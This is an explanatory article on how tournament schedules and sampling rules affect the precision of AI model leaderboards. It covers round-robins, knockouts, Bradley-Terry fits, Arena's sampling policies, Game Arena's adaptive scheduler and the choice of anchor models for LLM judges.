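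In a single round-robin, one direct wire with a conductance of 1 connects any two players, A and B. Six other routes each pass through a third player. Each of these routes has two wires in series, so its conductance is 1/2. The wires among the other six players don't matter because, by symmetry, they carry no current. The total conductance is 1 + 6 × 1/2 = 4, so the direct match supplies only a quarter of the information about the pair. The resistance is 1/4, and the variance is 4 × 1/4 = 1.0 for every pair.

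A knockout in which paired players meet four times also takes 28 matches. If the bracket is fixed in advance, so that results do not affect who meets whom, each link has four parallel wires, a resistance of 1/4 and a variance of 1.0.

The knockout therefore compares players who met as precisely as the round-robin does. But a knockout graph has no loops, so only one route connects any two players, and the variance grows by 1.0 with every link. In the standard bracket, if the favourites win, the route from player 5 to player 6 runs through players 4, 1, 2 and 3, which gives five links and a variance of 5.0.

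| Links between the players | Pairs | Variance | Standard error in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.0 | 174 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.0 | 246 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.0 | 301 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 347 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 388 |

The standard error is the square root of the variance and gives the typical size of the error. One unit of strength is about 174 Elo points. Even the round-robin is imprecise with so few matches. The players would need to repeat it about 300 times to reduce its standard error to 10 Elo points.

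Other ways of arranging 28 matches fall between these two. One has a single player meet each of the others four times. Another splits the field into two groups of four and plays a double round-robin in each, which takes 24 matches in total. The remaining four matches can link the groups through one pair of players who meet four times, or through four separate pairs who each meet once.

| Schedule | Average variance | Largest variance |
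|---|---|---|
| Round-robin | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Two groups, linked by four pairs | 1.34 | 1.7 |
| One player meets all the others | 1.75 | 2.0 |
| Two groups, linked by one pair | 1.86 | 3.0 |
| Knockout, each tie played four times | 2.43 | 5.0 |

The two group schedules differ in only four matches. Spreading those four over different players cuts the largest variance from 3.0 to 1.7, because comparisons between the groups no longer all depend on the same two players. This is why new opponents help more than repeat matches.

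The gap in error between good and bad schedules grows with the number of players. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) derived how the total squared error depends on the number of players, d, and the number of matches, n. The error grows as d²/n for the best schedules, which include a round-robin and a schedule in which everyone plays one central player. It grows at least as fast as d³/n if the players form a line and meet only their neighbours, or if they form two groups joined by a single link. Their simulations agreed, with the largest errors for the line and the linked groups.

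They also found that a sparse schedule can be among the best. In an expander graph, each player has only a few opponents, but removing a few pairings can't separate a large part of the field from the rest. With six opponents each, 300 models would need 900 different pairings, instead of the 44,850 needed for every model to meet every other.

In a well-connected graph, the precision of a comparison between two players depends mainly on how many matches each has played, and little on the graph's exact shape. Han and colleagues showed that when no pair meets more than once, the resistance between two players in such a graph is close to 1/m + 1/n, where m and n are their numbers of matches.

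Arena's published margins fit this pattern. If a model has n votes against similar opponents whose strengths are already well known, the variance of its score is about 4/n, which gives a 95% margin of about 681/√n Elo points. For the top four models in November, this formula gives 10, 5, 6 and 5 points, and Arena listed 10, 5, 6 and 6. Nearly all of the uncertainty at the top of that leaderboard therefore seems to depend on the number of votes, with weak links between models adding little.

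The same theory shows how uncertain the Swiss table above is. C and D played four matches each, including one against each other. By Han and colleagues' formula, the resistance between them is at least 0.375, so the standard error of their rating difference is at least 213 points. The fit corrects sensibly for opponents, but it placed D only 77 points ahead, and four rounds are far too few to establish which is stronger.

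### Close opponents and distant comparisons

Pairing close opponents makes each match more informative, but it can also leave some players connected only through long chains of other players. For example, eight players spaced 100 Elo points apart could play 28 matches either as a round-robin or by meeting only their immediate neighbours, four times each. The chances of a wrong order are calculated on the assumption that errors follow a bell curve.

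| Comparison | Variance, neighbours only | Variance, round-robin | Chance of wrong order, neighbours only | Chance of wrong order, round-robin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two middle players | 1.09 | 1.45 | 29% | 32% |
| First and last | 7.60 | 2.98 | 7% | 1% |

When players meet only their neighbours, the schedule compares the middle players slightly better and the extremes much worse. The better schedule depends on its purpose. Most inversions involve players of similar strength, so an organiser who only wants the right order may accept a large error in the distance from first to last. But an arena also publishes scores, which readers use to compare models far apart on the list.

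*Inclusion Arena* (2025) describes the same trade-off for a platform that draws its battles from real applications. It calculated the total variance of the ratings under different limits on the rating gap between paired models. In theory, an intermediate limit gave the lowest variance, because a narrow limit left the graph of battles poorly connected and a wide one allowed too many battles with predictable results. In the practical case, however, the choice of limit made little difference.

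*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) presents a method for choosing pairings that starts from a probability distribution over the players' strengths. The method calculates how much each possible set of pairings would be expected to change that distribution, then chooses the set with the largest expected gain in information. It favors matches between players of similar strength, and also matches involving a player about whom little is known. Glickman and Jensen tested it on simulated data against random pairing and a system then used in chess tournaments.

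### Players without a finite strength

These variances assume that a best-fitting set of strengths exists, which is not always true. Suppose a player wins all three of their matches against average opponents. The probability of that record is 75% if the player's strength is +400 and 97% if it is +800. It keeps rising with every further increase, so no finite strength fits best.

Lester Ford stated the general condition for finite strength estimates in 1957. Butler and Whelan (2000) put it in terms of teams in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. All the estimates are finite if and only if the teams cannot be split into two groups that either never played each other or played only games that the same group won. Equivalently, a chain of wins must lead from every team to every other team.

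A single knockout always fails the condition because its winner is unbeaten. Some pairs of players also have no definite order. If X beat Y and Y beat Z, the fit puts X above Z, but two players who lost in different halves of the first round have no chain of wins between them in either direction. Butler and Whelan showed that any probability for a match between them is then consistent with the data. In an eight-player knockout, 16 of the 28 pairs have no definite order.

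Swiss tournaments often have the same problem. With eight players, three rounds and no draws, one player always finishes unbeaten. The fit in the table above works because A drew with B, which counts as half a loss. The estimated gap between two groups can still be infinite when everyone has lost at least once, for example if four strong players beat one another in turn but win every match against the other four.

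The schedule affects how likely the estimated strengths are to be finite. With eight equal players and no draws, a single round-robin gives finite strengths 88% of the time. In the knockout with each tie played four times, a single 4–0 result prevents finite strengths, because no other games connect the two groups of players which that tie links. Each tie has a one-in-eight chance of ending 4–0, so the strengths are finite only 39% of the time, when none of the seven ties does. As *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out, an organiser can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results, so in advance they can only choose a schedule that makes it likely to hold.

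One remedy is to play more games, since even a weak player with some chance of winning will eventually beat a stronger one. The other is regularisation, which mildly penalises extreme strength estimates or adds a small amount of artificial data. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) makes a small change to the table of wins to guarantee a unique finite fit. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI models by users' choices between data analyses, uses a regularised Bradley-Terry fit.

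With few matches, the size of the adjustment largely determines the score. If we add half an artificial win and half an artificial loss to the record of the player with three wins from three against average opponents, the odds become 3.5 to 0.5, which puts the player 338 points above average. Adding a tenth of each instead puts the player 597 points above average. For a model that has won 640 of 1,000 battles, adding the half-win and half-loss changes the score by about a tenth of a point.

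## How arenas choose opponents

Each time a user starts a battle, the arena's software draws two models instead of following a fixed schedule. A sampling rule sets the probability of each pairing. Over many thousands of battles, these probabilities determine how many votes each model collects and which models meet at all.

### A rule that fills gaps

In 2024, Chiang and colleagues described an "active" sampling rule for Chatbot Arena. For each pair of models, the site estimates how often one beats the other, and the margin of error on that estimate shrinks as the pair's battles accumulate. The rule draws a pair with a probability proportional to the amount by which one more battle would shrink its margin:

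weight of a pair = √(v / n) − √(v / (n + 1)).

Here n is the number of battles the pair has had and v is the variance of the outcome. For a single battle that one model wins with probability p, v = p(1 − p). The weight is approximately √v / (2 × n^1.5), which falls quickly as n grows.

For an evenly matched pair, v is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. After 100 battles, the weight is 0.5 × (1/√100 − 1/√101), or 0.000248. After 400 battles it is 0.000031, about an eighth as much. The closeness of the contest matters far less. If one model wins 90% of the time, the square root of v is 0.3, so an even pair gets only 1.67 times the weight of a 90–10 pair with the same number of battles. On a scale where an even pair with 100 battles has a weight of 100, the weights are:

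| Battles so far | Even pair | 90–10 pair |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60 |
| 200 | 35 | 21 |
| 400 | 13 | 7.5 |
| 1,600 | 1.6 | 0.9 |

A lopsided pair with 100 battles therefore takes priority over an even pair with 200. If the rule ran for a long time on a fixed set of models, each pair's number of battles would become proportional to the fifth root of v, so an even pair would have only about 23% more battles than a 90–10 pair.

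The formula for choosing opponents gives infinite weight to a pair that has never met, so an operator who followed it literally would have every pair meet once before any pair met twice. A new model's matches would come first, because it has met nobody. An organiser partway through a round-robin works in much the same way, looking for fixtures that haven't been played, whereas a Swiss organiser would look at the standings.

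These calculations treat v as the variance of one battle's result. For the published formula, Chiang and colleagues calculated v after dividing each result by the probability of drawing that pair. This makes v larger for pairs that the site seldom draws, so the rule gives even more priority to pairs with few battles.

Chiang and colleagues tested the active rule by simulation. They fitted model strengths to 213,576 real votes, generated new votes from those strengths, and compared the rule with drawing pairs at random. Estimating the win rates of all pairs to a given precision took 4,400 votes with the active rule and 6,800 with random draws, or 54% more. The gap was much smaller for the models' scores, which determine their leaderboard ranks. Estimating those to a precision of 0.3, or about 52 Elo points, took 16,400 votes with the active rule and 17,200 with random draws, or 5% more.

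The difference makes sense because a Bradley-Terry fit can estimate how two models compare from their battles against other models, even if the two have rarely met. Adding battles between them helps mainly when someone wants to know how they do against each other directly.

Before this, the site had changed its approach more than once in less than a year. At the launch in 2023, LMSYS used a form of seeding, pairing models according to the ranking it expected from its own benchmarks. It then switched to uniform draws, as in a random round-robin, to cover more of the field. By January 2024, according to Chiang and colleagues, it was concentrating votes on models of similar performance because those results were the most uncertain. This brought it closer to Swiss pairing.

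### Pairing by rating

The platform described in *Inclusion Arena* is closer to a Swiss tournament, because its sampling rule favours opponents with similar ratings. This requires some idea of a new model's rating before its regular battles begin. The platform inserts battles into conversations in two apps, one for chatting with fictional characters and one that offers AI agents for practical tasks.

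The platform uses placement matches to rank a new model by binary search. The newcomer first plays a set number of battles against the model in the middle of the ranking. If it wins most of them, it next plays the model in the middle of the upper half; if it loses most, it plays the one in the middle of the lower half. The search stops when the newcomer wins about half its battles against an opponent, or when fewer than three models remain in the range. With 48 ranked models, the newcomer faces about five opponents at most.

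As in a Swiss tournament, winners move on to stronger opponents, but the binary search permanently rules out half the remaining range at each step. One of the platform's tests used ten battles per step. With ten battles, a newcomer 100 Elo points stronger than its opponent has an 11% chance of losing more than it wins, which sends the search the wrong way, and a 16% chance of a 5–5 result, which could end the search too early. The damage is limited because placement supplies only a starting estimate, which later battles can correct.

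After placement, the platform uses proximity sampling. It first draws one model, favouring those that have seldom been paired with one of their close neighbours in the ratings. It then draws an opponent whose rating is within a set limit of the first model's, favouring those paired with it least. The rule therefore also fills gaps in the comparisons between models of similar strength, much as a Swiss organiser avoids rematches. The operators drew pairs at random for the first ten or so models because proximity sampling needs existing ratings.

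*Inclusion Arena* reports several tests of this rule. One simulation had 100 models with ratings between 400 and 1,400 and between 10,000 and 100,000 battles. The estimated ratings were most accurate, and Kendall's tau was highest, when the limit was about 150 points. In a related calculation, the rule reduced the total variance of the ratings, compared with random sampling, by 37% at 10,000 battles and by 32% at a million. Random sampling would need about 59% more battles to match the rule in the first case and 46% more in the second.

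These gains depend on the 1,000-point spread of the simulated ratings. The top hundred models on Arena's November leaderboard spanned only 87 points, so a 150-point limit would exclude no pairings among them. The rule would save votes only by preventing pairings between strong models and much weaker ones further down the list.

The results were more mixed in a replay of 1,093,875 real Chatbot Arena votes on 129 models, which left out ties and added votes in date order after an initial 20%. Narrow limits left the comparison graph poorly connected and did worse than the site's own sampling. The rule began to match or beat the site's sampling at a limit of about 250 points, where it still used more than 56% of the votes. With 66% of the votes, its typical error was 3.07 Elo points, while the site's sampling needed just over 75% to reach 3.00. Requiring each model to meet a minimum number of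 its neighbours made the results worse.

The replay measured error against scores fitted to the full set of votes, so it shows how quickly each method approaches the site's eventual scores, which may be wrong. The saving was also far smaller in the replay than in the simulation, which would make sense if most of the benefit comes from avoiding very uneven battles and little from matching models closely.

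A final test compared the platform's real votes with an artificial set of the same size in which every pair was equally likely to meet. Resampling each set 100 times showed how stable the ratings were. Of the 15 models with fewer battles under proximity sampling, 11 still had more stable ratings than in the artificial set. A few recently added models had less stable ratings.

### Letting a sorting algorithm choose

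Computers sort lists efficiently by skipping comparisons whose result they can infer. If A ranks above B and B above C, A need not be compared with C. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) proposes ranking AI models this way. No live arena is known to use the method, but it shows how far an operator could reduce the number of pairs compared.

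A sorting algorithm needs a definite answer each time it compares two models, but a single vote is unreliable, so the method turns each comparison into a series of votes with no fixed length. Each model has a running total that starts at 1. In a simple version, each vote multiplies the winner's total by 1.5 and the loser's by 0.5. The series ends when either total reaches 1/α, where α is the error rate the organiser will accept. If α is 5%, 1/α is 20, which a model passes after eight straight wins. The full method adjusts the multipliers to the results so far, and the chance of naming the weaker model stays at or below α however long the series lasts.

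The cost depends heavily on how close the two models are. If people choose prompts at random, the number of votes needed is roughly

ln(1/α) / [ln 2 + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)].

At α = 5%, this gives about 75 votes for a 100-point gap, which corresponds to a 64% win rate, and about 45,000 votes for the four-point gap between the top two models on Arena's November leaderboard. A Swiss tournament or a Bradley-Terry fit can continue without resolving such a pair, but a sorting algorithm that has selected the pair for comparison can't continue until it has a result.

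Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reduce the amount of evaluation needed by also choosing the prompts. A language model predicts which prompts are likely to produce a clear preference, and the method uses those more often. It then corrects the result so that it still represents the full set of prompts. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the whole procedure produced accurate rankings with about 7% to 22% of the evaluation budget. Arena could adopt only part of this, because its users write their own prompts.

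### Arena's published policy

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, now follows a looser rule than any of these. Under its policy, which covers both battles and its agent mode, a public model's chance of selection is "typically uniform", with adjustments for the integrity of the leaderboard and the experience of users. The policy gives no figures for these adjustments. Every battle must include at least one publicly available model, and at least 20% of battles must be between two public models, so up to 80% can include an unreleased model that a developer is testing.

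Drawing opponents uniformly at random gives a round-robin only on average. With 300 models and 100,000 battles, each pair would meet 2.2 times on average, but about 11% of pairs would never meet. The same applies to the ordinary chats that Arena turns into battles, because Arena draws both models at random.

An earlier version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, gave "increased sampling for new and/or leading public models" as an example of the adjustments. The current version omits the example, but its wording still allows the practice, so Arena may still be doing it.

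LMArena (2025) published its sampling policy in May of that year. A model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had collected 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after that. The ten models with the highest scores had a weight of 3, to give visitors a better experience. The best model from each of the ten leading providers had a weight of 1, to keep the battles diverse.

To see what these weights would do, suppose that 100 models are available, of which one is new and ten others are the leaders, and that the site draws two different models in proportion to their weights:

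| Model | Weight | Share of battles it appears in |
|---|---|---|
| New | 5 | 7.9% |
| Top ten | 3 | 4.8% |
| Any other | 1 | 1.6% |

With equal weights, every model would appear in 2% of battles, and the new model would reach 3,000 votes after 150,000 battles across the arena. With the unequal weights, it would reach that number after about 38,000. The unequal weights would also raise the share of battles between two top-ten models from 0.9% to 5.4%. They produced many more close contests at the top of the table, even though the rule did not depend on the gap between the two models.

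Because this rule gives leaders extra weight, it resembles a knockout in giving more matches to the players who may finish first. In a 32-player knockout without placement matches, the finalists play five matches each, while half the players play only one. In an arena, however, a low-ranked model keeps playing, at least until the operator retires it. If a leader collects three times as many votes as an ordinary model, its margin of error is about 42% narrower, which is useful where scores are only a few points apart.

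Uneven sampling could also bias the scores. Arena says that reweighting the battles keeps its scores unbiased "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set", but it has also reported that reweighting widens the margins of error.

### Sampling rates in early 2025

Outsiders measured the rates shortly before LMArena published those weights. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, collected battles from the site between January and March 2025. Several of them worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and they began the study after one of its models seemed to appear less often than its competitors. For each provider, they reported the highest share of a single day's battles in which any one of its models took part:

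| Provider | Highest daily share for one model |
|---|---|
| Google | 34% |
| OpenAI | 34% |
| xAI | 22.0% |
| Meta | 17.9% |
| Reka | 3.3% |

The weights from May 2025 would not produce a share of 34%. In the example above, a new model appears in about 8% of battles, and even with only 40 models available it would appear in 15%. Either the site gave some models much larger weights early in the year, or the measured maximum overstates those models' usual share.

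Chance probably accounts for part of the difference. The sample contained about 5,800 battles, or about 64 a day if Singh and colleagues collected them evenly over the three months. At that rate, a model that appeared in 20% of the arena's battles would exceed 30% of the day's sample on two or three days by chance. Providers with many models also had more opportunities to record an unusually high day. But chance cannot plausibly explain a tenfold difference between Google or OpenAI and Reka.

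LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* did not dispute these rates. It said that the site showed the best models more often "regardless of provider" to improve users' experience, and that the largest companies often had several of the best models. This is compatible with what Singh and colleagues measured, since a rule based on quality can still favour a few companies. The two sides disagree about whether an arena should give leading models so many more battles.

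LMArena objected to a claim that open models made up only 8.8% of the leaderboard, and said the correct figure was 40.9%. The lower figure left out open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not everything else needed to reproduce them. Singh and colleagues find that open-weight models account for 29.7% of the data and fully open-source models for 8.9%, a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

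Singh and colleagues recommended returning to the active rule from 2024, which they said the site did not appear to be following. That rule would direct votes to neglected pairs of models, regardless of who built them. Judging by its own test, though, it would make the scores only slightly more precise than uniform draws would. The stronger argument for the rule is that a published formula leaves the operator less discretion and lets outsiders check whether the site is following it.

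### How many pairs have met

None of these rules has produced anything like a complete round-robin on Arena. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) analysed the site's data as of September 2024, which contained 1,374,996 comparisons among 129 models. Of the 8,256 possible pairs, 3,455 (42%) had met at least once.

The pairs that had met averaged 398 battles each. The same votes spread evenly over every possible pair would have given each pair 167. The other 58% of pairs had never met, but this does not prove that the site neglected them, because many of those models were never available at the same time. Even a strict gap-filling rule would have left some pairs unplayed.

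The average model had faced 54 opponents, far more than a field of this size needs to be well connected, so the missing pairs matter less than one would expect from their number. If results are non-transitive, though, they are a bigger problem, because a wrong prediction about two models can't be caught without direct battles between them.

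## Experiments that rank AI models with tournament schedules

An arena that relies on human votes can't easily test its own schedule, because nobody knows the true order of the models and users supply a limited number of votes. Kaggle and Google DeepMind can test schedules more easily in Game Arena, where AI models play each other at chess, poker and other games. The rules of each game determine the winner, and the operators choose every pairing and can run as many matches as their budget allows.

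The platform's operators at first ran complete round-robins. In the tournaments described in *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), each pair of models played 40 games of chess or 20,000 hands of poker, so ten models needed 900,000 hands of poker. The operators also published knockout brackets, but based their own analysis on the round-robins. By November 2026 the platform had ten games and 39 models, which form 741 pairs in a single game. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the scheduler that now sets how many matches each pair plays.

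### A round-robin that stops early

The scheduler treats each game separately and starts with the same target number of matches for every pair. It then repeats four steps about every four minutes.

1. It fits Bradley-Terry strengths to all finished matches in that game, counting a draw as half a win. A penalty on extreme strengths keeps an unbeaten model's strength finite.
2. For each pair that has met, it divides the gap between the two fitted strengths by the standard error of that gap. The normal curve converts the result into a confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the order is right. A pair that has not met gets 50%.
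3. It lowers the pair's target once the confidence, q, passes 95%. If T is the starting target, the new one is T × (1 − [(q − 0.95) / 0.05]³), rounded down.
4. It requests more matches for any pair that has played fewer than its target. If later results reduce the confidence, the target rises again and the pair resumes play.

In chess, T is 20 for each assignment of colours, or 40 games per pair. The formula gives these targets:

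| Confidence in the order | Gap in standard errors | Target games per pair |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or less | up to 1.64 | 40 |
| 97% | 1.88 | 36 |
| 98% | 2.05 | 30 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 18 |
| 99.5% | 2.58 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 2 |

Matches against other opponents can determine which of two models ranks higher after the two have met only twice. The scheduler concentrates on closely matched models, as a Swiss tournament does, because those matches are the most informative, but it also makes every pair meet at least once. This makes it a round-robin in which lopsided pairings end early.

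Checking the confidence so often makes it more likely to cross the threshold by chance. The cubic formula limits this risk because it barely reduces the target when the confidence is just above 95%. After 20 games of chess, a pair stops only if the confidence exceeds about 98.8%. Unlike the sorting method of Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, the rule has no guaranteed error rate. Plomecka and colleagues call the confidence a scheduling signal, not a calibrated probability. Without a guarantee to meet, the scheduler can stop testing a close pair after 40 games and leave its order uncertain.

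### Replaying a complete chess tournament

To check what the skipped matches would have changed, researchers need their results. Plomecka and colleagues had one suitable record, a chess round-robin from before the current leaderboard. Its 18 models form 153 pairs, and each pair played 40 games, for a total of 6,120 between December 2025 and May 2026.

They ran the scheduler's code on this record. Whenever it requested two more games for a pair, one with each assignment of colours, they supplied two from the pair's recorded games. They repeated this 200 times, shuffling the order of each pair's games. The scheduler stopped after 1,462 games on average, or 24% of the tournament. For comparison, the researchers spread the same number of games evenly over all pairs, about 9.6 each. They ranked the models from each sample with the same Bradley-Terry fit and compared both rankings with the one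 from all 6,120 games.

| Agreement with the complete tournament | Scheduler | Even spread |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.978 | 0.9585 |
| Pairs in a different order, out of 153 | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Runs with the same top five models | 100% | 54.5% |
| Typical difference in scores (Elo points) | 36.2 | 34.1 |

The scheduler's tau was higher than the even spread's in 71.5% of the runs and lower in 10%. The even spread needed 60% of the tournament, about 3,700 games, to match the scheduler's tau. Both schedules drew games from the same record, with equal budgets and the same ranking rule, so the better order must come from the schedule. This is the cleanest evidence that a finding about tournament formats carries over to AI models.

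More than half of the improvement came from the six pairs within 40 Elo points of each other. The scheduler assigned all of them the maximum 40 games and put them in the same order as the complete tournament 75% of the time, compared with 61% for the even spread. Pairs more than 400 points apart stopped after an average of 2.4 games.

The last row of the table shows that the order improved but the scores did not. The same trade-off appeared when eight players met only their neighbours.

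The scheduler was no better at identifying the winner either. The complete tournament's runner-up came first in 77.5% of the scheduler's runs, compared with 47% of runs with the even spread. This is weak evidence that the scheduler was wrong, since the top two models were only 6.7 points apart, with a margin of error of more than 60 points either way. But if luck alone had decided between them, the scheduler should have favoured each about half the time. The two schedules tended to produce different winners even though they drew on the same games.

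The replay probably also makes the scheduler look better than it is. It compares each ranking with the one from the complete tournament, and for the closest pairs the scheduler used all 40 of the tournament's games, while the even spread used about ten. If a weaker model won most of those 40 games by chance, reproducing that result would still count as agreement.

### Simulations with known strengths

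Simulations avoid this problem. Plomecka and colleagues simulated fields of 10 to 50 models, with strengths that had a standard deviation of 220 Elo points and a limit of 40 games per pair. The inversions in this table follow from their values of Kendall's tau:

| Models | Games, full round-robin | Games, scheduler | Games saved | Inversions, full round-robin | Inversions, scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
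| 10 | 1,800 | 691 | 62% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 7,600 | 2,391 | 69% | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 30 | 17,400 | 4,969 | 71% | 8.0 | 11.5 |
| 40 | 31,200 | 7,820 | 75% | 11.2 | 17.8 |
| 50 | 49,000 | 11,625 | 76% | 16.6 | 28.7 |

The scheduler can skip more games as the number of models grows, because the fit can compare each model with the others through more opponents. With 50 models, it skipped three-quarters of the games but produced 73% more inversions than the full round-robin.

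For an operator who can't afford the full round-robin, the fairer comparison is between the scheduler and a shorter round-robin of equal cost. With 30 models, the scheduler made 11.5 inversions and the shorter round-robin made 14.6, a reduction of about 21%. The reduction was about 16% with 50 models and 47% in the chess replay. The overlap between the scheduler's games and the yardstick probably explains part of the larger reduction in chess, though the two fields of competitors also differed. The scheduler's advantage appeared only after about 15% of the full schedule, because it uses the first rounds to estimate each competitor's approximate rank.

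The savings stayed between 70% and 77% when the researchers changed the spread of strengths, added draws and gave the first player an advantage. Among pairs whose confidence had passed 95%, the fitted order was wrong in 0.13% of cases. However, the simulations drew every result from a Bradley-Terry model, so they can't show what happens when results are non-transitive and matches against third parties mislead the fit. The replay avoided this assumption by using real games, but it covered only chess.

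Both tests also had wider gaps between players than a chat arena does, so a chat arena would probably save less. On Game Arena's November chess leaderboard, 39 models spanned 1,648 Elo points, while the top 100 models on Arena's text leaderboard spanned 87.

### Savings on the live platform

Across the ten games, the live scheduler used 147,015 matches. Playing every scheduled pair to its limit would have taken 384,200. The 61.7% reduction cut the cost of running the models from $3.81 million to $1.44 million. Pairs within 40 points of each other used 96% of their limit, while pairs at least 500 points apart used about 16%.

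The percentage depends partly on the limits, which the operators chose for practical reasons without calculating how many matches they needed. A higher limit would make the same scheduler look more efficient. The live results also cannot show how accurate the rankings are, because checking that would have required completing the round-robins, at a cost of another $2.37 million.

A counting error inflated some of the savings. In two of the games, each model plays as a team of two copies of itself. The scheduler compared each copy on one side with each copy on the other, so it recorded each result four times. This repetition roughly halved the apparent standard error, so a pair whose order was 79% certain would have looked 95% certain.

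In simulations of the two team games, counting each result once reduced the savings from 80% to 69% in one and from 76% to 63% in the other. It also made the scheduler's confidence more reliable. In the first game, the share of pairs treated as settled that were in the wrong order fell from 1.68% to 0.26%. The published leaderboard counted each team result once, so the error affected which matches were played but not how much each result counted. The eight other games saved 61.9%, and the platform would have saved 53.3% even if the team games had saved nothing.

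Another simulation tested how well the scheduler places a newcomer on the overall leaderboard, which combines all ten games into one score. Plomecka and colleagues removed each of the 39 models in turn, then reinserted it with results drawn from its fitted strength in each game. On average, the scheduler placed the model 1.31 ranks from its position on the live leaderboard, compared with 2.74 ranks when the same number of matches was spread evenly.

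Plomecka and colleagues explain why this result, which looks like another clear win, is weak evidence about random error. When they removed luck by replacing the random results with their expected values, the distances hardly changed, at 1.29 and 2.72 ranks. The test measured how closely each schedule resembled the one behind the live leaderboard, where the same scheduler had chosen the matches.

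The three top models also ended the simulation 61 to 71 points below their live scores, because the simulated scheduler gave them fewer matches against much weaker opponents than the live scheduler did. A model can be much better than an opponent at one game and equal to it at another. No single score fits both games, so the fitted score depends on how many matches of each kind the model plays. Adding more matches chosen in the same way would not return the scores to their live values.

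Plomecka and colleagues connect their scheduler to research on "active evaluation", in which a method chooses what to test next and researchers track the error in its ranking. They report that Lanctot and colleagues (2026) compared several methods against a known true ranking and found Elo a reliable baseline, though Soft Condorcet Optimization did better on real data from Atari games. Both Elo and Soft Condorcet Optimization turn results into ranks, so the difference between them may have more to do with the ranking rule than with the choice of matches.

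### When everyone meets the same opponent

Many automated benchmarks pick one model as an anchor and compare every other model with it, using another AI model as the judge. With 22 models, this schedule takes about a tenth of the comparisons in a complete round-robin.

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They had five AI judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on every one of the 750 prompts, which took 866,250 comparisons. They then ranked the models again from only the comparisons with one anchor, and repeated this with each of the 22 as the anchor. The results for one judge, DeepSeek-V3, included these:

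| Anchor | Kendall's tau with the complete round-robin | Pairs in a different order, out of 231 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (best) | 0.957 | 5 |
| Average of all 22 anchors | 0.901 | 11 |
| o3 (worst) | 0.818 | 21 |

Only the models' opponents changed. The prompts, answers and judge were the same each time, and every model had the same number of comparisons with the anchor. The ranking rule can't explain the gap either, because when all models face one opponent, a Bradley-Terry fit puts them in the same order as their win rates against it.

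The worst anchor, o3, was the strongest model in the complete round-robin. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts couldn't separate the other models because they all lost. Weak anchors had the opposite problem, since the other models tended to all beat them, and models in the middle made the best anchors. Comparisons with Chatbot Arena's human ranking showed the same pattern, but agreement was much lower, with a tau of 0.324 for o3 and 0.581 for the best anchor.

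Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that two models got different verdicts against the same anchor in 45% of cases with o3 as the anchor and 61% with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor. The choice of anchor matters when two models are close. If one model does better on 55% of the prompts that separate them, an ordinary statistical test would need 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting its advantage. With o3 as the anchor, that means 1,372 prompts in total, almost twice as many as the benchmark has.

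Differences in informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in quality between anchors. Some of the rest may be chance, and some may come from non-transitive results, which would make each anchor produce a different ranking no matter how many prompts the researchers added. Don-Yehiya and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2025), among others, as showing that one can't safely infer how two models compare from their results against an anchor. They note that other researchers have proposed dynamic matching, which pairs models according to earlier results, as an alternative, but that it complicates the evaluation.

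They advise avoiding anchors when comparing three models or fewer, and otherwise choosing a mediocre one. An anchor that beats every other model reveals little about which of them is strongest, just as a grandmaster who beats every club player reveals little about how those players compare.

### A knockout for every prompt

Son, Oh and colleagues (2024) replaced the shared opponent with knockouts in *Arena-Lite*. Their software draws a new random bracket for each prompt, so 500 prompts produce 500 knockouts. An AI judge decides each match by comparing the two models' answers. The software then fits one Bradley-Terry model to all the matches.

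This removes the main weaknesses of a single knockout. An unlucky draw affects one prompt in 500, and a model that loses in the first round returns for the next prompt. The fit ignores the round in which a match took place, so the bracket does not directly affect the final ranking. The format's remaining effect is on the number of matches each model plays, since only winners advance to the next round.

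Son and colleagues compared their method with the usual shared baseline, using 19 models and the Chatbot Arena ranking as the yardstick. They measured agreement by Spearman's correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to 1 but depends on the distances between ranks. These are medians over 500 trials:

| Judge | Prompts | Shared baseline | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.895 | 0.905 |
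| GPT-4o | 250 | 0.963 | 0.960 |
| GPT-4o | 500 | 0.964 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4o mini | 500 | 0.912 | 0.933 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 500 | 0.756 | 0.811 |

The knockouts usually did slightly better than the baseline method, and at 500 prompts they used 9,000 comparisons instead of 9,500. Both methods used the same prompts, answers and judges. One scored the models by win rate and the other by a Bradley-Terry fit, but these rules give the same order when every model faces the same opponent, so the gain comes from the schedule.

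Each comparison with a baseline tests one of the 19 models, while each knockout match tests two. A model therefore appears in about 947 matches on average instead of 500. By Han and colleagues' approximation, this reduces the variance of a typical comparison between two models by almost half.

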